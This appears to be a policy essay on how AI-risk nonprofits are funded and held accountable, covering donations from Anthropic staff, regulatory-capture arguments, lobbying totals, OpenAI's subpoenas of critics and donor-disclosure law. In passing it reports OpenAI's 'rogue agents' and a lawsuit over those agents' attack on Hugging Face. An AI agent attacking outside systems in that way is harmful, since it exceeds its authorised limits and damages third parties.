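Anthropic employees who own shares in the company could soon be funding the groups that are supposed to check its work. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this could happen without bad intentions. Karnofsky has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to possible external reviewers. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies' stock market listings. A law that slowed AI development could therefore reduce the income of the groups that campaigned for it.

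AI risk nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer asked in March 2026.

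Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The groups' policy positions partly support his claim. Sponsors of SB 1047 wanted more than Anthropic did, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 opposed any override of stricter state laws, although Anthropic's draft bill would have allowed such overrides. But most of those positions predate the new wealth, so they can't show how the groups will behave once they depend on it.

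### Do safety rules help the largest firms?

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the firms they should restrain. Deborah Raji objected to licences on these grounds. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, suspected an agenda to control who may develop large language models. He thought any limit on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already ahead.

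The newest version concerns a proposal by Dario Amodei that the largest companies should be free to coordinate on slowing their work. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) object to the proposal, which they see as the beginnings of a cartel. They suspect that the companies are interested in a pause more because of their heavy spending than because of safety, and would rather see officials use existing laws.

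The worry about a cartel is reasonable, because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down can protect their lead and save money. But the nonprofits have mostly asked for oversight from outside the industry. The September coalition wanted binding government standards and compulsory outside evaluation, and the state legislators who proposed a slowdown wanted outsiders to verify it.

The laws that have passed don't look much like capture by the biggest firms. California, New York and the EU all place their heaviest duties on the most advanced developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the toughest of the state bills. A better case for capture is that companies weakened the rules until they could accept them. SB 53 lost its audit requirement this way, despite the nonprofits' opposition.

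Anthropic is harder to classify because, as with SB 53, it may sincerely want a rule and also gain when the rule binds its rivals. The company spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

### Extinction and present harms

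Venkatasubramanian, who feared that Congress would neglect present harms, has called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" that comes close to fearmongering.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives a philosophical account of how this happens. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Its supporters often compare options by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, cutting its probability by one percentage point counts as saving ten billion, more than everyone now alive. By this reasoning, any present injustice matters less, however serious it is.

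Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are personal guesses, collected by polling experts about unprecedented events. The method also undervalues dangers that are hard to model. Human rights abuses might weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but that chain has too many steps for a neat estimate. And the method gives no special weight to rights, which most people think no one may trade away, however large the benefit.

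This is a strong objection to that kind of calculation, but many people who fear advanced AI don't need the calculation. If a disaster could happen within ten years, the lives of people already born are reason enough to prevent it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the label "long term" is probably inaccurate for this reason. They also find that people in both camps support many of the same policies, and disagree about whether money and attention for one cause reduce what the other receives.

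Recent events offer evidence for both sides. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its remit and kept its work on catastrophic risk, and the EU delayed its rules on recruitment software but not those on frontier models. There is no sign that AI risk groups asked for either change. In the fight over preemption, they worked with child-safety groups to protect state laws on chatbots and deepfakes as well as the laws they had backed themselves.

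AlgorithmWatch also argued that fear of extinction suits AI companies because it does not threaten anyone's near-term profits. Later events have weakened that claim. In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year "given everything happening with safety", and two months later California sued the company over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### No members and no voters

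AI risk nonprofits generally answer to a board that chooses its own successors, and in practice to their donors. Unlike trade unions and companies, they generally have no members or shareholders who can vote out the leadership. Courts and tax authorities can punish a charity for breaking the law, but not for giving legislators poor advice.

Berger defends this independence. He says philanthropy should support causes that have "a strong ethical argument" but no market and would not win a majority vote, such as farm animal welfare. Governments and companies had little interest in AI safety ten years ago, and without private donors some of the research that officials now rely on would not exist.

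Berger's defence works better for research than for legislation. Someone who thinks a grant for shrimp welfare is foolish can ignore it, but a law on AI binds people who disagree with it. The nonprofits can answer that they only make proposals and elected politicians decide. Polls suggest that most Americans want stricter rules for AI, so on the broad question the groups are closer to majority opinion than his argument assumes.

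Taxpayers also bear part of the cost of donations whose purposes they did not choose. A founder who gives shares to charity can deduct their full market value and never pays tax on the gain, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire*. Some members of Congress have objected to the lost revenue.

### The comparison with industry

Company lobbying is far larger than anything the small nonprofits do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Those four companies together spent more in one quarter than GovAI spent in all of 2025.

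Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI that year, and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that the vast majority represented corporate interests.

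Companies have also paid for government expertise. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a senior official in Biden's science office. Schmidt held large investments in AI at the time. Venkatasubramanian called Coefficient Giving's network "the same playbook".

Groups calling for AI safeguards outspent the industry's super PACs in the 2026 elections, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million in political gifts from the AI industry includes Anthropic's money for the safety side. Coefficient Giving committed well over twice as much to AI safety in 2025 as lobbyists earned from AI that year, although most of its money went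 to research and training.

The comparison shows that a group of ten people isn't drowning out the industry in Congress, but it doesn't justify hiding donors. Legislators know roughly what Meta wants from an AI bill, but when they meet a researcher from an unfamiliar institute, they may have no idea who pays for the work. Small groups can disclose their donors as easily as large ones.

### Subpoenas and political attacks

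In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents from its critics. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, which then had three staff and was still campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, personally.

OpenAI subpoenaed Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, at his home in Oklahoma. He said publicly that he would happily have disclosed whether Musk funded him. OpenAI instead asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

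Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He said it was normal for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, denied any suggestion of an ulterior motive in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

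OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk. Encode had filed a brief in his lawsuit and had taken money from the Future of Life Institute, which he advises, according to an article on MEXC. But OpenAI didn't need a record of conversations with Congress to find out about funding. A company with hundreds of lawyers can also seriously burden three people by making them answer, whether or not it intends to.

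Officials have applied pressure too. According to the Washington Examiner, Senator Ted Cruz wrote several letters to federal agencies in 2024, arguing that AI staff on loan from outside organisations might serve those organisations' funders. Congress has every right to ask who pays for advice to the government, but a party in power might use that right to investigate only the groups it dislikes. President Trump's allies have already campaigned against some of them.

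### What the law makes public

The amount of information available depends mostly on the legal form a donor or group chooses.

| Legal form | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Income, spending, top salaries, grants and lobbying costs | Donors' names |
| Private foundation, such as Good Ventures | All of the above, plus its main donors | Why it chose each recipient |
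| Donor-advised fund | Grants from the charity that runs it | Which donor recommended each grant |
| Limited liability company | Almost nothing about its giving | Any grants it prefers not to publish |
| 501(c)(4) | Income, spending, lobbying costs and election spending | Most donors' names |
| Super PAC | Spending, and donors who give more than $200 | The people behind a nonprofit that gives to it |
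| British charity | Yearly accounts | Most donors' names |
| Group on the EU Transparency Register | Lobbying staff, subjects and the largest donors | Smaller donors and what the group asked for |

Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It voluntarily publishes many of its grants. Most of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving goes through Good Ventures or donor-advised funds, so their money can be easy or almost impossible to trace, depending on which they use.

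American lobbying reports list the subjects and cost of a group's lobbying, but the group doesn't have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is for fellows to disclose more. David Skaggs, the former congressman, wants to know "where these folks are coming from". A Senate office could learn most of what it needs from a form that named both the fellowship and its main funders, provided that someone checked and published the form. Nonprofits could publish the same information on their own websites without waiting for Congress.

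The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure for all groups that spend money on elections, and ultimately an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires. Ending unlimited spending would require overturning Supreme Court precedent. Disclosure rules face legal limits too. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their main donors to the state, because it could discourage people from supporting unpopular causes. OpenAI's subpoenas show that this concern is real, so a sensible rule might apply only to large donors and to groups that lobby.

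Conflict-of-interest rules like METR's would help at groups that evaluate companies, but the rules get harder to keep as more of the field's money comes from Anthropic's staff. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that people will struggle to resist competitive pressure without accountability for the whole industry.

Winters, writing for the privacy group EPIC, wanted Congress and federal agencies to fund their own AI oversight so they would not depend on outsiders with conflicts of interest. This would address the cause of most of these disputes, since offices accept outside help mainly because they lack specialists. Berger partly agrees and hopes regulators will eventually hire the experts philanthropy has trained, but he says government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

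Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to Congress and the agencies paying fellows themselves. Horizon took 35 fellows in 2026. At Horizon's base salary of $130,000, the government could pay that many for about $4.6 million a year, less than Meta spends on lobbying in three months.
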